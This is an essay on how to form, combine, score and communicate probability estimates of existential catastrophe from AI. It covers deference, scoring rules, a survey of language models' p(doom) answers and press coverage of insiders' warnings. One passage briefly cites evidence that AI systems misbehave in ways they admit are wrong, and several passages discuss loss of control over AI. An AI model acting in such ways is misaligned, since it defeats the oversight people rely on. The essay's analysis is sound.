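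Peerhood is hard to establish for existential risk, because nobody has a record of correct forecasts about it. Superforecasters have excellent records on questions that resolve within a few years, but that may not carry over to AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of happening. Experts in AI safety know more about the technology, but people who consider the danger negligible seldom make a career of studying it, so the field attracts those who were already worried.

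*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Perhaps learning about the subject makes people worry, but worry also makes people read about the subject, and the survey can't separate the two explanations. A pessimist who cites the result as a reason to ignore skeptics is assuming that the learning causes the worry.

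Anna may also reject Ben as a peer because they disagree about nearly everything relevant. If she thinks he is wrong about when superintelligence will arrive, how hard it is to control and whether governments will act, she will hardly trust his conclusion. This is reasonable if she has grounds for her views on those questions. However, Ben can say the same about her, and if their whole dispute consists of such questions, she still needs a reason to trust her answers over his.

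The number of people who disagree with her matters only to the extent that they reached their opinions independently. If Ben has nine colleagues who all learned to think about AI from him, hearing from them adds little. Statisticians can measure the effect. If everyone's errors are about the same size, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of *r*, averaging *n* people's answers is as useful as averaging

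*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

fully independent people. With a correlation of 0.5, ten people are worth 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand are worth fewer than two. AI safety researchers share much of their reading, and superforecasters may share habits, such as a strong presumption that the world will carry on much as before. A survey with hundreds of respondents may therefore contain only a few truly separate opinions.

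The remaining premise is that Anna and Ben have the same evidence. If they do, the gap between 50% and 5% suggests that at least one of them has reasoned badly, and moving toward the middle is a sensible precaution. If they don't, Anna should ask Ben what he knows. He may have good reasons she has never considered, and the right answer could even be lower than 5% or higher than 50%.

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two ideal reasoners can't knowingly remain in Anna and Ben's position. If they start from the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities are common knowledge between them, those current probabilities must be equal. They don't have to exchange their evidence, because each learns enough from the other's number. The tournament's participants didn't behave this way, so either they didn't reason ideally or they started from different priors.

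Anna's best reason for keeping her estimate is that she and Ben have different priors. Some philosophers think that the same evidence can permit more than one reasonable response, so Ben's 5% and her 50% could both be rational. In that case, his number would not be evidence that she had made a mistake. The adversarial collaboration fits this view fairly well, since its participants discussed the same arguments for weeks and still disagreed. But if Anna accepts that 5% is just as reasonable as 50%, she needs a reason to act on her own number, and the fact that it is hers is not a very good one when the decision affects everybody.

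Other philosophers object that whether to move depends on who is right. If Anna has reasoned correctly, her evidence supports 50% whatever Ben thinks, and splitting the difference would take her away from the correct answer. That is true, but she can't use it to decide what to do, because Ben feels just as sure that he has reasoned correctly. They would do better to look for the step where their reasoning diverges. According to *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyzed podcast interviews with leading optimists and pessimists, people who disagree about AI risk differ mainly in their causal models and forecasts rather than their moral values. Questions about causes and forecasts at least have answers, though Anna and Ben may have to wait for some of them.

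None of these premises holds perfectly for existential risk, so nobody is obliged to adopt the average view. But the premises hold well enough to make very confident positions hard to defend. Someone who puts the risk at 99.9% or 0.001% has to believe that nearly every informed person who disagrees has made a serious mistake, and that she would have noticed if the mistake were her own.

### Counting an opinion twice

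An all-things-considered estimate is the right one to act on, but it distorts the average when people combine it with other estimates. A writer on LessWrong who dislikes the term p(doom) explains this with a jar of beans. One person guesses that it holds 1,000. An expert is about to write 5,000, sees the first guess, and writes 3,000 instead. If the expert had written 5,000, the average would have been 3,000. Instead it is 2,000, because the first person's opinion now has three-quarters of the weight.

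Whether this distorts an average of AI forecasts depends on how people adjust. Suppose one well-known researcher privately puts the risk at 50% and four colleagues each put it at 5%.

| What they publish | Well-known researcher | Each colleague | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their independent impressions | 50% | 5% | 14% | 5% |
| Estimates moved halfway to the group's mean | 32% | 9.5% | 14% | 9.5% |
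| The same, except that only the colleagues move, and halfway to the well-known researcher | 50% | 27.5% | 32% | 27.5% |

If everyone moves toward the mean by the same proportion, the mean stays at 14%, but the median nearly doubles and the group seems to agree much more than it really does. If the colleagues defer to the famous researcher, the mean more than doubles, because that person's opinion now has 60% of the weight instead of 20%. A journalist who saw only the last set of numbers might report that five experts had independently concluded the risk was high.

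The second row describes what happens in a careful Delphi study, and the third what could happen after a Nobel laureate gives an interview. Hinton's case shows the effect in the other direction. If an analyst averages his 10–20% with the estimates of the colleagues he was deferring to, their optimism counts twice, once in their own numbers and again in his.

The LessWrong writer's remedy is to give his unadjusted number, 100%, to people who want an average. The number is that high because he fails whenever he tries to tell a concrete story in which superintelligence goes well without some mysterious breakthrough. He doesn't believe doom is certain, and his estimate falls considerably once he allows for his own ignorance, but he thinks this allowance should not go into the average.

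His diagnosis is correct, but an independent impression should leave out only other people's opinions, and his 100% also leaves out his own doubt about whether his failure to imagine a good outcome means that there isn't one. If everybody reported 100% or 0% according to which stories they could tell, the average would work like a vote. But it works badly when his 100% is mixed with ordinary estimates. If nine other people include their doubts and report 10%, the mean is 19%, and his estimate contributes more than half of it. With a geometric mean of odds, his 100% would make the result 100% whatever the other nine thought.

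A commenter on the post objected that an outside view need not come from other people. He forms his own by asking how similar situations turned out, such as the meeting of humans and Neanderthals, or early governments' attempts to train armies that would not overthrow them. Such comparisons are a person's own work, so she should keep them in the number she gives to someone calculating an average and remove only the adjustment for what others believe.

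It may be even more useful for people to report how far their evidence has moved them. In the writer's example, a man called Gloomer, who is gloomy by temperament, starts with odds of 99 to 1 that humanity will go extinct. He then studies a promising safety technique and ends up at 9 to 1. His evidence favors survival by a factor of 11, but a listener who asks only for his p(doom), which is still 90%, will conclude that he has bad news. A listener who started at even odds and trusted his reading of the evidence should drop to about 8%. Few people know their own starting point this well, but many could say whether what they have learned made them more or less worried.

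Deferring to people can also tempt them to exaggerate. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum says he partly defers "at a discount" to people who know a lot about AI and give high estimates, which is partly why he ends up near 5%. He noticed that this gives them a reason to state even higher estimates, since that would move him closer to what they think is the truth. If they did, he would have to increase the discount, and he would learn less and less from their numbers.

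### From 3% to 17.42%

One forecaster has published the whole calculation behind his all-things-considered estimate, twice, and the two attempts show how much depends on the method. In 2025 he went through 11 reasons for thinking that doom will not happen, which the podcaster Liron Shapira had collected, and gave each a probability. One version of the post arrived at a 30.63% chance of doom. The forecaster thought this was too high and multiplied it by three corrections:

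- 0.75, because people have predicted the end of the world many times and been wrong.
- 0.2, because superforecasters put the risk far lower.
- 0.6, because AI developers and government officials, who ought to know, were not behaving as if they were in danger.

Together these multiply the estimate by 0.09, reducing it to 2.76%. His later account of the same exercise starts from about 37.5% and ends at 3.38%.

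He called the corrections Bayes factors, which multiply the odds of an event, but he applied them to the probability instead. Applied to the odds, they would have turned 30.63% into 3.8% and 37.5% into 5.1%. The mistake matters more for people with higher estimates. One of his readers pointed out that his method could not give an answer above 9%, which is what somebody certain of doom would report. Applied correctly, the same factors would lower an estimate of 99% to about 90%.

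The three corrections may also overlap. If superforecasters give low numbers partly because so many predictions of doom have failed, then the 0.2 already includes some of the 0.75 correction, and multiplying the two counts those failures twice.

When he recalculated in 2026, his estimate from the 11 claims had risen to 42.22%, partly because of recent evidence that AI systems misbehave in ways they admit are wrong. He also decided that his corrections had been a mistake. He dropped the one for failed prophecies because most earlier prophets of doom had little connection to the relevant science, and because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of extinction. He also dropped the one for developers and officials. Developers may see the danger and go ahead anyway, and by then more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to help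 control the pace of development.

He kept only the superforecasters, and gave their estimate a weight of 60% and his own a weight of 40%:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

Nearly all of the rise from 3.38% to 17.42% came from the change of method, as he acknowledges. Under the old method, his new starting figure would have given 3.80%, so news about AI accounts for less than half a percentage point.

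The new method is better because it makes the deference visible and raises the highest possible answer from 9% to 40.5%. It still combines forecasts of different things, since the superforecasters' 0.88% is their median for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, which is not the outcome he was estimating. This mismatch matters little, because nearly all of the result comes from his own number. Using the superforecasters' 2.4% for 2100 instead would raise the result only to 18.3%. The weight and the decision to average percentages rather than log-odds matter much more.

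| Weight on the superforecasters | Result if he averages percentages | Result if he averages log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21.6% | 7.5% |
| 60% | 17.4% | 4.9% |
| 80% | 9.1% | 2.1% |

He calls the 60% "largely arbitrary" and says he could have adjusted logarithmically instead, so by his own account he could reasonably have published almost any figure in this table.

The decimals in 17.42% let a reader check the arithmetic and find out exactly which inputs produced the answer, which would be harder if he had written "about 15–20%". They don't indicate how accurate the estimate is, and he adds that he has wide error bars in both directions. Changing the weight on the superforecasters from 60% to 61% would lower the result by 0.4 points, so even the first decimal place depends on a distinction he doesn't claim to be able to make.

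## Whether a stated range can be tested

Forecasting tournaments can test whether the difference between 60% and 61% is worth stating, because they score thousands of answers after the questions resolve. If a forecaster's fine distinctions are only noise, they don't improve the forecaster's score. These methods work well for single probabilities but much less well for ranges, even when the question is about an election rather than an existential catastrophe.

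### Scoring a single probability

The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a forecast of 60% scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't. Any one score depends partly on luck, so tournaments average scores over many questions.

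Squaring the difference gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose a forecaster's credence is 30%. If she reports 30%, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If she reports 10% or 50%, it is 0.25. In general, someone with credence *p* who reports *q* has an expected score of

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

She can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if *q* equals *p*. This makes the scoring rule strictly proper, meaning that only an honest report gives the best expected score. Many reasonable-looking rules aren't strictly proper. If the score were the absolute difference instead of the squared difference, her best report would be 0%, with an expected score of 0.3 compared with 0.42 for the honest report.

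The log score is also strictly proper. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so confident mistakes get much larger penalties. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty.

Proper scoring rules also determine what a forecaster with a spread of probabilities should report. Take the researcher who finds five accounts of AI equally likely, with risks of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. Her expected score for any report is the average of its expected scores under the five accounts. Each of those scores is linear in the account's probability, so the average depends only on her mean, 12.2%, and that is what she should report.

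| What she reports | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, her median | 0.120 | 0.57 |
| 12.2%, her mean | 0.107 | 0.37 |
| 50%, her highest value | 0.250 | 0.69 |

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give different advice in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They note that the log score penalizes underestimates of rare events far more than overestimates, and conclude that a forecaster with a wide range should rationally report "the higher end", which would inflate estimates of AI risk. For this researcher, the higher end is the worst of the three reports under both rules. In a footnote, they correctly state that a proper rule rewards reporting the mean, and add that the median may be closer to what people intuitively mean by a true belief.

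That correction makes the complaint much weaker, because the mean is the researcher's credence and reporting it doesn't inflate anything. Their original advice is nearly right in one respect. If a forecaster gives even odds to a risk of 1% and a risk of one in a million, her mean is 0.5%, half the higher figure and 5,000 times the lower.

### Nothing for the interval to contain

People can check a range of dates, such as Shane Legg's for human-level AI, once the event happens. If someone gives many 90% intervals for dates, prices or temperatures, about nine in ten should contain the true value.

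There is also a proper way to score a single interval of this kind. For a 90% interval, a standard rule adds the interval's width to 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it, and lower scores are better. If a share price ends at $30, an interval of $10–35 scores 25, and an interval of $5–25 scores 20 + 20 × 5 = 120. An interval of $0–100 scores 100, so the rule also penalizes giving a huge range to be safe.

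A 90% interval for the probability of extinction, such as 2–40%, can't be checked against the outcome. Extinction either happens or doesn't, so in hindsight the only candidates for the true value are 0% and 100%, and the interval contains neither. Even if the interval is meant to contain the objective chance of extinction, nobody can rerun human history to measure that chance.

Collecting many different one-off events provides only a limited test of stated ranges. Suppose an analyst gives a range of 10–30% to each of 100 unrelated events. If 60 of them happen, her ranges were in the wrong place. If about 20 happen, the result fits equally well whether every event had a probability of 20% or half had 10% and half had 30%. The count can't show whether 10–30% was a better range than 19–21%.

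The same difficulty arises for anyone who tries to score a whole second-order distribution. One person is certain that the risk is 20%, and another gives even odds to 1% and 39%. Both have a credence of 20%, so under any rule that scores reports against the outcome, any given report has the same expected score for both. The same report is therefore best for both, and no such rule can make both of them do better by reporting their true distributions.

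Machine-learning researchers ran into this problem when they tried to train models to output a distribution over probabilities instead of a single probability. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) found that the scores used in training encouraged models to show too much or too little confidence, and that the reported uncertainty didn't shrink as the models received more data. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) extended the result and concluded that no score seems to reward honesty about such distributions the way proper scoring rules do for single probabilities.

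### What a range could predict instead

A speaker can make her range testable by turning it into a forecast of her later estimate. Instead of saying that the probability is 5–25%, she could say she is 90% sure that her estimate on January 1, 2029 will be between 5% and 25%. Anyone can then ask her for it on that date. But she chooses the later number herself, and may keep it inside the range to avoid embarrassment.

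A person's record of estimates can also reveal noise. If her credence never drifts in a direction she could have predicted, the expected sum of the squares of all its future changes is at most *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is her current credence. For someone at 50%, the limit is 0.25. The daily swings that Paul Christiano described, from 50% to 66% to 33%, add up to 0.16² + 0.33², or about 0.13. Those two changes alone amount to more than half the limit, which fits his view that they were mostly imprecision.

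A forecaster could instead give a range for what other people would say, as Gregory Lewis does when he gives an interval for the median answer of superforecasters. Someone could test that interval by convening a panel of superforecasters. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used a related method called reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it produced forecasts as good as those from traditional scoring when researchers tried it on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. They doubt that it works for AI risk, because it depends on the assumptions that effort brings people closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to guess what others will say. The tournament's medians are now public, so future participants could start from those, and a range might then predict a panel's median well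 because the panel's members had copied the published one.

A stated range is often most useful when it covers a measurable quantity that the risk depends on. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) divides the risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks into the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage if it does. Investigators can at least partly observe all of these, so evidence could show that a range for any of them is wrong.

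But inputs that are easy to measure may not matter much. On Metaculus, more than 1,300 people gave a combined 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, with parity defined by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought the definition too weak to mean much for policy. A speaker who gives a range for an input should therefore also say what she would conclude from each result. She might put extinction at 10% if developers can reliably detect deception in their models by 2029, and at 40% if they can't.

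### Scores for sets of probabilities

A person with an imprecise credence wants to report her whole set of probabilities. Could a scoring rule reward her for reporting it honestly?

Suppose a rule penalizes only the squared error of the upper bound if the event happens, and only that of the lower bound if it doesn't. A range of 0–100% then always gets a perfect score. Adding a penalty proportional to the range's width prevents this. If the penalty is 0.32 times the width, someone whose credence is exactly 20% does best by reporting exactly 20%, but someone at exactly 50% does best by reporting 32–68%. If it is 0.5 times the width, everyone with an exact credence does best by reporting it. But then, under every probability in an imprecise credence, the report with the best expected score is also a single number rather than a range.

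Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, generalized the Brier score to forecasts with a lower and an upper probability. In the full version of the paper, published in 2012, they proved that no continuous rule that scores such forecasts with a single number is strictly proper.

Some philosophers see the theorem as a reason to doubt imprecise credences. James Joyce holds both that accuracy determines whether credences are rational and that thin evidence calls for a set of probabilities. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that he can't keep both views. In *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, Schoenfield (2017) argues that people who judge credences by accuracy must deny that imprecise ones are ever required, and will find it hard even to permit them. A defender can answer that accuracy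 isn't all that matters in a belief. That answer may save imprecise credences, but it doesn't help anyone check a stated range.

Later work avoids the theorem by involving the person who will use the forecast. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025), the decision maker tells the forecaster how she might turn a range into a decision. In a simplified version, a minister announces that she will toss a coin to decide whether to act on the lower or upper end of the range, and will pay the forecaster by the Brier score of the end she uses. If he calculates his expected payment for each end from the same end of his own range, he does best by reporting both truthfully. If she had promised to use only the upper end, he would have had no reason to report the lower end truthfully.

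Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, argue that no one can evaluate an imprecise forecast "in the void", so they score a range by the results of acting on it. For example, a range for the chance of rain scores badly if a listener who prepares for the worst case leaves her umbrella at home and it rains. They also found that the best-scoring forecast need not be calibrated, so a range can be useful for decisions without being a trustworthy statement of uncertainty.

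Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, keep the ordinary scoring rules but look at all the single numbers a person would be willing to submit. If she accepts any forecast that is best according to at least one probability in her set, as Isaac Levi's rule allows, those numbers are exactly her set. If she uses maximin, she will submit only one number, and under the Brier score it is the number in her range closest to 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice is therefore correct for a forecaster who has a range of 1–39%, can't weight the values in it, and wants to limit her worst expected score. She should report 39%. If her range were 60–95%, the same caution would lead her to report 60%.

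All three approaches could be useful for weather or elections, but they are little help with extinction because they need somebody to observe the outcome and pay the forecaster.

### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Even single probabilities are hard to test when the events are very rare. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who forecast events with true probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Both know every true probability. F reports it exactly, and G does too, except that she reports 1% for anything less likely, even a one-in-a-million event. They calculate that F would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of beating G under the log score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

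So many forecasts are needed because G's habit affects only 1% of them and worsens her score very little each time. Her average disadvantage per forecast is proportional to the square of her 1% minimum under the log score and to its cube under the Brier score. Luck in the outcomes affects her scores far more, and the number of forecasts needed to detect the disadvantage grows with the inverse square of its size. That gives 1/0.01⁴, or a hundred million, for the log score and 1/0.01⁶, or a trillion, for the Brier score.

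These figures assume that F and G forecast different events. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, because they give identical answers to 99% of them. Roughly 100,000 shared questions would then be enough under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a probability below 1%, and a tournament limited to such events would need only those.

Extreme overestimates are even easier to catch. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and is right, there is a 95% chance that at least one will happen. If the real probabilities are near one in a million, almost certainly none will.

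Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call the systematic overestimation of rare risks undetectable, but they are right that it can't be detected from the records forecasters have now. The Good Judgment Project, a large study of geopolitical forecasting, gathered answers to 380 suitable questions in four years, and few tournaments ask hundreds of questions about very unlikely disasters. Even a good record on such questions might not carry over to forecasts of extinction from AI.

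### Evidence on precision and width

The Good Judgment Project's forecasts show how much precision improves accuracy on ordinary questions. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) analyzed 888,328 of these forecasts, made by 1,832 people between 2011 and 2015. They rounded each forecast to the middle of a broader category, much as an analyst does when replacing a number with a phrase, and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became.

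| Number of equal categories | Similar to reporting | Median worsening, all forecasters | Median worsening, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Phrases such as "likely" or "very unlikely" | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| 3 | Low, moderate or high confidence | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| 2 | "We judge that it will" or "will not" | 22.1% | 141.7% |

Rounding reduced accuracy most for the best forecasters, which supports Lewis's case against it. By a conservative measure, the average superforecaster could use about 11 categories, more than the seven phrases intelligence agencies use but far fewer than the 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100.

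The benefit of precision was least certain at the extremes, where many estimates of existential risk lie. For forecasts of 0–14%, rounding improved the median Brier score by 0.5% for forecasters as a whole but worsened it by 32% for superforecasters. Forecasters made these predictions an average of only 76 days before the questions closed, so the results are weak evidence about anyone's ability to distinguish 3% from 5% in forecasts for 2100.

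In a study of range widths by Murray and colleagues, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would affect ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For each quantity, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The researchers then checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's average, as someone who takes disagreement seriously should.

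The correlation between width and distance from the group averaged 0.38, but it varied from 0.08 for one expert, whose ranges hardly widened where colleagues disagreed, to 0.8 for another. Some of the correlation may be due to scale, since questions about large numbers tend to produce both wide ranges and big disagreements. The measure also doesn't test accuracy, because the whole group could be far from the truth.

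### Intervals from 241 language models

Language models will give a 90% interval for the probability of existential catastrophe when asked. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Kauk took the question word for word from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, using a version without a deadline. Each model gave a best estimate, a 90% interval, a main cause and a short explanation. Kauk repeated the question five times at every reasoning setting a model offered, from no reasoning to maximum effort.

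The models' median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. That range shows how much the models differed from one another and is separate from each model's own intervals. The estimates of researchers who had answered the same question varied far more, with the middle 90% running from 0% to 70%. In 88% of the models' answers, the main cause was loss of control over AI.

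More reasoning barely changed the estimates but raised the upper ends of the intervals. With no reasoning, the upper end was 1.5 percentage points lower than with medium reasoning, and the lower end was half a point higher. At maximum effort, the upper end was 2.7 points higher than with medium reasoning. Newer models also gave higher upper ends, but their estimates were no higher and agreed more closely. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0% for a typical model priced at $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% for one priced at $16.

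The model was asked for bounds such that it was "90% confident the probability lies between them". The prompt didn't specify which probability, and several readings are possible.

The intervals widened as the model reasoned more, while the estimates hardly moved. If the intervals were predictions of what the model would say after further reasoning, they should usually have narrowed. They could instead reflect variation between runs. Nearly half of the variation in single answers came from asking the same model the same question again, but variation between runs has no obvious connection to a tail of higher risks.

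They could also summarize human opinion. Surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters came up in 18% of the explanations, and Kauk thinks the estimates plausibly reflect an average of what people have written. Alternatively, the models may have learned from their training text what an interval around 10% usually looks like. Whatever it represents, such an interval would extend further above 10% than below it, because there is little room below.

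Kauk raises the possibility that newer models have some knowledge of their own abilities and base their answers partly on it. The results are compatible with this but don't establish it. If longer reasoning had uncovered real grounds for thinking the risk might be very high, the best estimate should normally have risen too. For instance, moving a tenth of a distribution's weight from 30% to 40% raises the mean by one percentage point unless something else offsets it. But the estimates may have been closer to medians, which can stay the same while the upper tail grows.

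Kauk used one English prompt and notes that a model's outputs are not beliefs. A small change to the prompt would make the intervals testable. Researchers could ask each model for a 90% interval for either the estimate it will give at maximum effort or the median estimate of the models released next year, and then count how many intervals contain the actual value.

### Signs that a range could be wrong

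A range is informative only if something could show that it was mistaken. The clearest sign of this is that the speaker can name a result that would move her estimate outside the range and a date by which people might know the result. It also helps if she gives a best estimate alongside the range.

The width of a stated range should vary with the question. Someone who gives 10–90% for extinction from AI, for a treaty limiting AI and for a recession next year is probably expressing a general reluctance to commit. Inconsistent answers can show that a range is careless before any outcome is known. One of Murray and colleagues' experts gave the same estimates for easy and hard tasks, and another's estimate for AI-assisted attacks was a third of the one for attacks without AI.

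A speaker's earlier ranges are evidence too, if they were for something observable. About one in ten of her 90% ranges should miss the true value. If 30 independent 90% ranges all contain it, they were probably too wide, because well-judged ranges would all contain it only 4% of the time.

Suppose a researcher says, "I'm at 20%, and I'm 90% sure I'll be between 8% and 45% at the end of 2028, depending mostly on whether we learn to detect deception." Her colleagues can ask her again then and check whether her estimate moved in the direction that the research on deception implied. If she says only "10–90%" and can't think of anything that would change it, they can't test her range.

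## How audiences understand hedged estimates

Most people who come across an estimate of existential risk never get to ask the speaker what would change it. They read one sentence, often after a journalist has shortened it, and decide what it means. Researchers who study hedges measure whether people understand the hedge, whether they trust the number and the speaker, and what they are then willing to do. A hedge can improve one of these outcomes and worsen another. For example, a listener may understand that a speaker is unsure and think less of her for it, or may trust her completely but misread her number.

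### From Coxon's post to the headlines

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Hubinger gave a probability, which Coxon had not, and used a later deadline.

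Some headlines merged Coxon's and Hubinger's forecasts. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributed Hubinger's probability to Coxon but kept the earlier deadline. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, attributed Hubinger's ten-year deadline to Coxon. Shendruk's article, like Chen's headline, wrongly moved Hubinger's 10% forward to 2030. Chen's headline also omitted the word "personally", which marked the figure as one man's view, and the ">" sign, which made it a lower bound. Readers who continued to the key points of Chen's article could find Hubinger's forecast reported correctly.

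Coxon's post had over 150 million views after two days, according to Forlini (2026). Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Within about 48 hours of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

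The number alone can't explain this reaction, because Geoffrey Hinton had been giving 10–20% for years. Lichtenberg points to public anger about data centers. In a recent Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of people did not want companies to build them rapidly. He also suggests an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep encountering it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. View counts record only how often a post appeared on a screen, not how many readers took the 10% for a measurement, a guess or a sales pitch.

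Axios reported that people outside the labs increasingly heard a safety alarm rather than an expression of deep uncertainty, as if Boeing's head of safety had warned them about the next generation of aircraft. Passengers who got such a warning would probably assume that he had test results or knew of a particular fault. Hubinger had no record of past catastrophes to draw on, so anyone who thought his number rested on that kind of evidence misunderstood its basis.

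Audiences who took Hubinger's statement as a warning were not mistaken. A credence of 10% is still 10% when it comes from ignorance, and Hubinger said he was worried because Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Many readers doubted the speakers' motives. Axios reported that some saw Hubinger's post as fear marketing, weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Coxon said he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation because he had left two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This is a good answer for Coxon, but it doesn't apply to Hubinger, who gave the 10% estimate and still worked at Anthropic.

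Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express more fear in private. A reader who believes him has reason to treat a cautious public estimate as a softened version of a higher private one. A laboratory head who says "perhaps 5%, but I'm very unsure" might alarm that reader more than one who says "10%".

### Fifteen percent from an optimist

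Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave a p(doom) of about 15% in a 2023 interview and presented it as an optimist's answer. It is optimistic compared with the views of people who expect AI to kill everyone unless something changes. But it is three times the median answer of the AI researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, and only slightly below the one-in-six chance of dying in a round of Russian roulette.

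Both readings use the same number but compare it with different things. *The taming of uncertainty* (2019), a talk on risk communication, distinguishes the factual information in a probability or a range from what it suggests people should think and decide. Khan's number was the factual part, and calling herself an optimist suggested that listeners could relax. A table of p(doom) values includes only the number, so a reader who sees her there may well count her as worried.

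Such episodes are weak evidence of how much a hedge affects an audience, because the speaker, the news and the public mood all change at once. Experiments can vary the hedge and hold the rest constant. The experiments described below covered topics such as unemployment, football and hostage rescues, but none asked about human extinction, so applying each result to p(doom) requires a separate argument.

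### What people take probability words to mean

The probability vocabulary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the best-studied case. In a 2014 study with samples from 24 countries, David Budescu and colleagues found that people interpreted these terms as probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range next to each term brought readers' interpretations closer to the intended ones.

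Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built lists of probability phrases and defined each phrase using evidence of what people already take it to mean. Readers understood these lists better than the ones used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the US National Intelligence Council and Britain's Defence Intelligence.

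Official word lists also define the same terms differently. A US intelligence analyst would call Khan's 15% "very unlikely", which covers 5–20% on the intelligence scale. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change would call it only "unlikely", because it reserves "very unlikely" for probabilities of up to 10%. Few members of the public know either scale.

If listeners also interpret words about extinction risk as closer to 50% than the speaker intended, replacing a small number with a word could make the risk sound larger. A speaker who thinks the risk is 3% and says "very unlikely" to avoid alarming people may leave some listeners thinking it is 15% or 20%. The climate studies give some reason to expect this, since global warming is also a politically charged danger, but they tested statements about rising temperatures and seas, not human extinction.

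Words that describe a possibility are even more open to interpretation. Coxon's "could kill us all" is literally true at any probability above zero, so one reader may take it to mean a remote possibility and another may take it as a prediction.

Numbers also cause problems when the risk is very small. When the organizers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament surveyed the public, people's own estimates of the probability of extinction changed more than a millionfold with the format of the question. The survey didn't test how people understand someone else's estimate, but they would probably struggle with a range such as 0.001–1%.

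### What people see inside a range

A range leaves listeners to guess which values in it are most likely. Three studies in *At Home on the Range* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) found that these guesses differed widely. People who were better with numbers more often assumed something like a bell curve, with the middle values most likely. Adding a best estimate encouraged this assumption, and simple graphs reduced the differences between readers. The results were similar whether the range covered a probability or an outcome such as a temperature, so they are more relevant to p(doom) than most of this research.

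Three people can hear "10–90%" correctly and still infer different average risks. The first imagines a bell curve centered on 50%, which gives an average of 50%. The second thinks that 10% is the most likely value and that the likelihood falls steadily to zero at 90%, which gives an average of 37%. The third imagines the reverse, which gives an average of 63%.

Readers' politics may influence how they interpret a range. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) reports two further studies in which people's motives and worldviews affected the distribution they saw inside an ambiguous range. Differences in numerical skill and general reasoning ability did not explain the effect, which weakened when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear.

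This is a serious problem for ranges about AI risk. Someone who thinks the danger is hype can hear "10–90%" as "probably near 10%", while someone campaigning for a pause can hear "quite possibly 90%", and both can quote the speaker accurately. The remedy in the experiment was to explain the distribution, which requires the speaker to have one. Leike attached no weights to the values in his 10–90%, so he had no distribution to explain.

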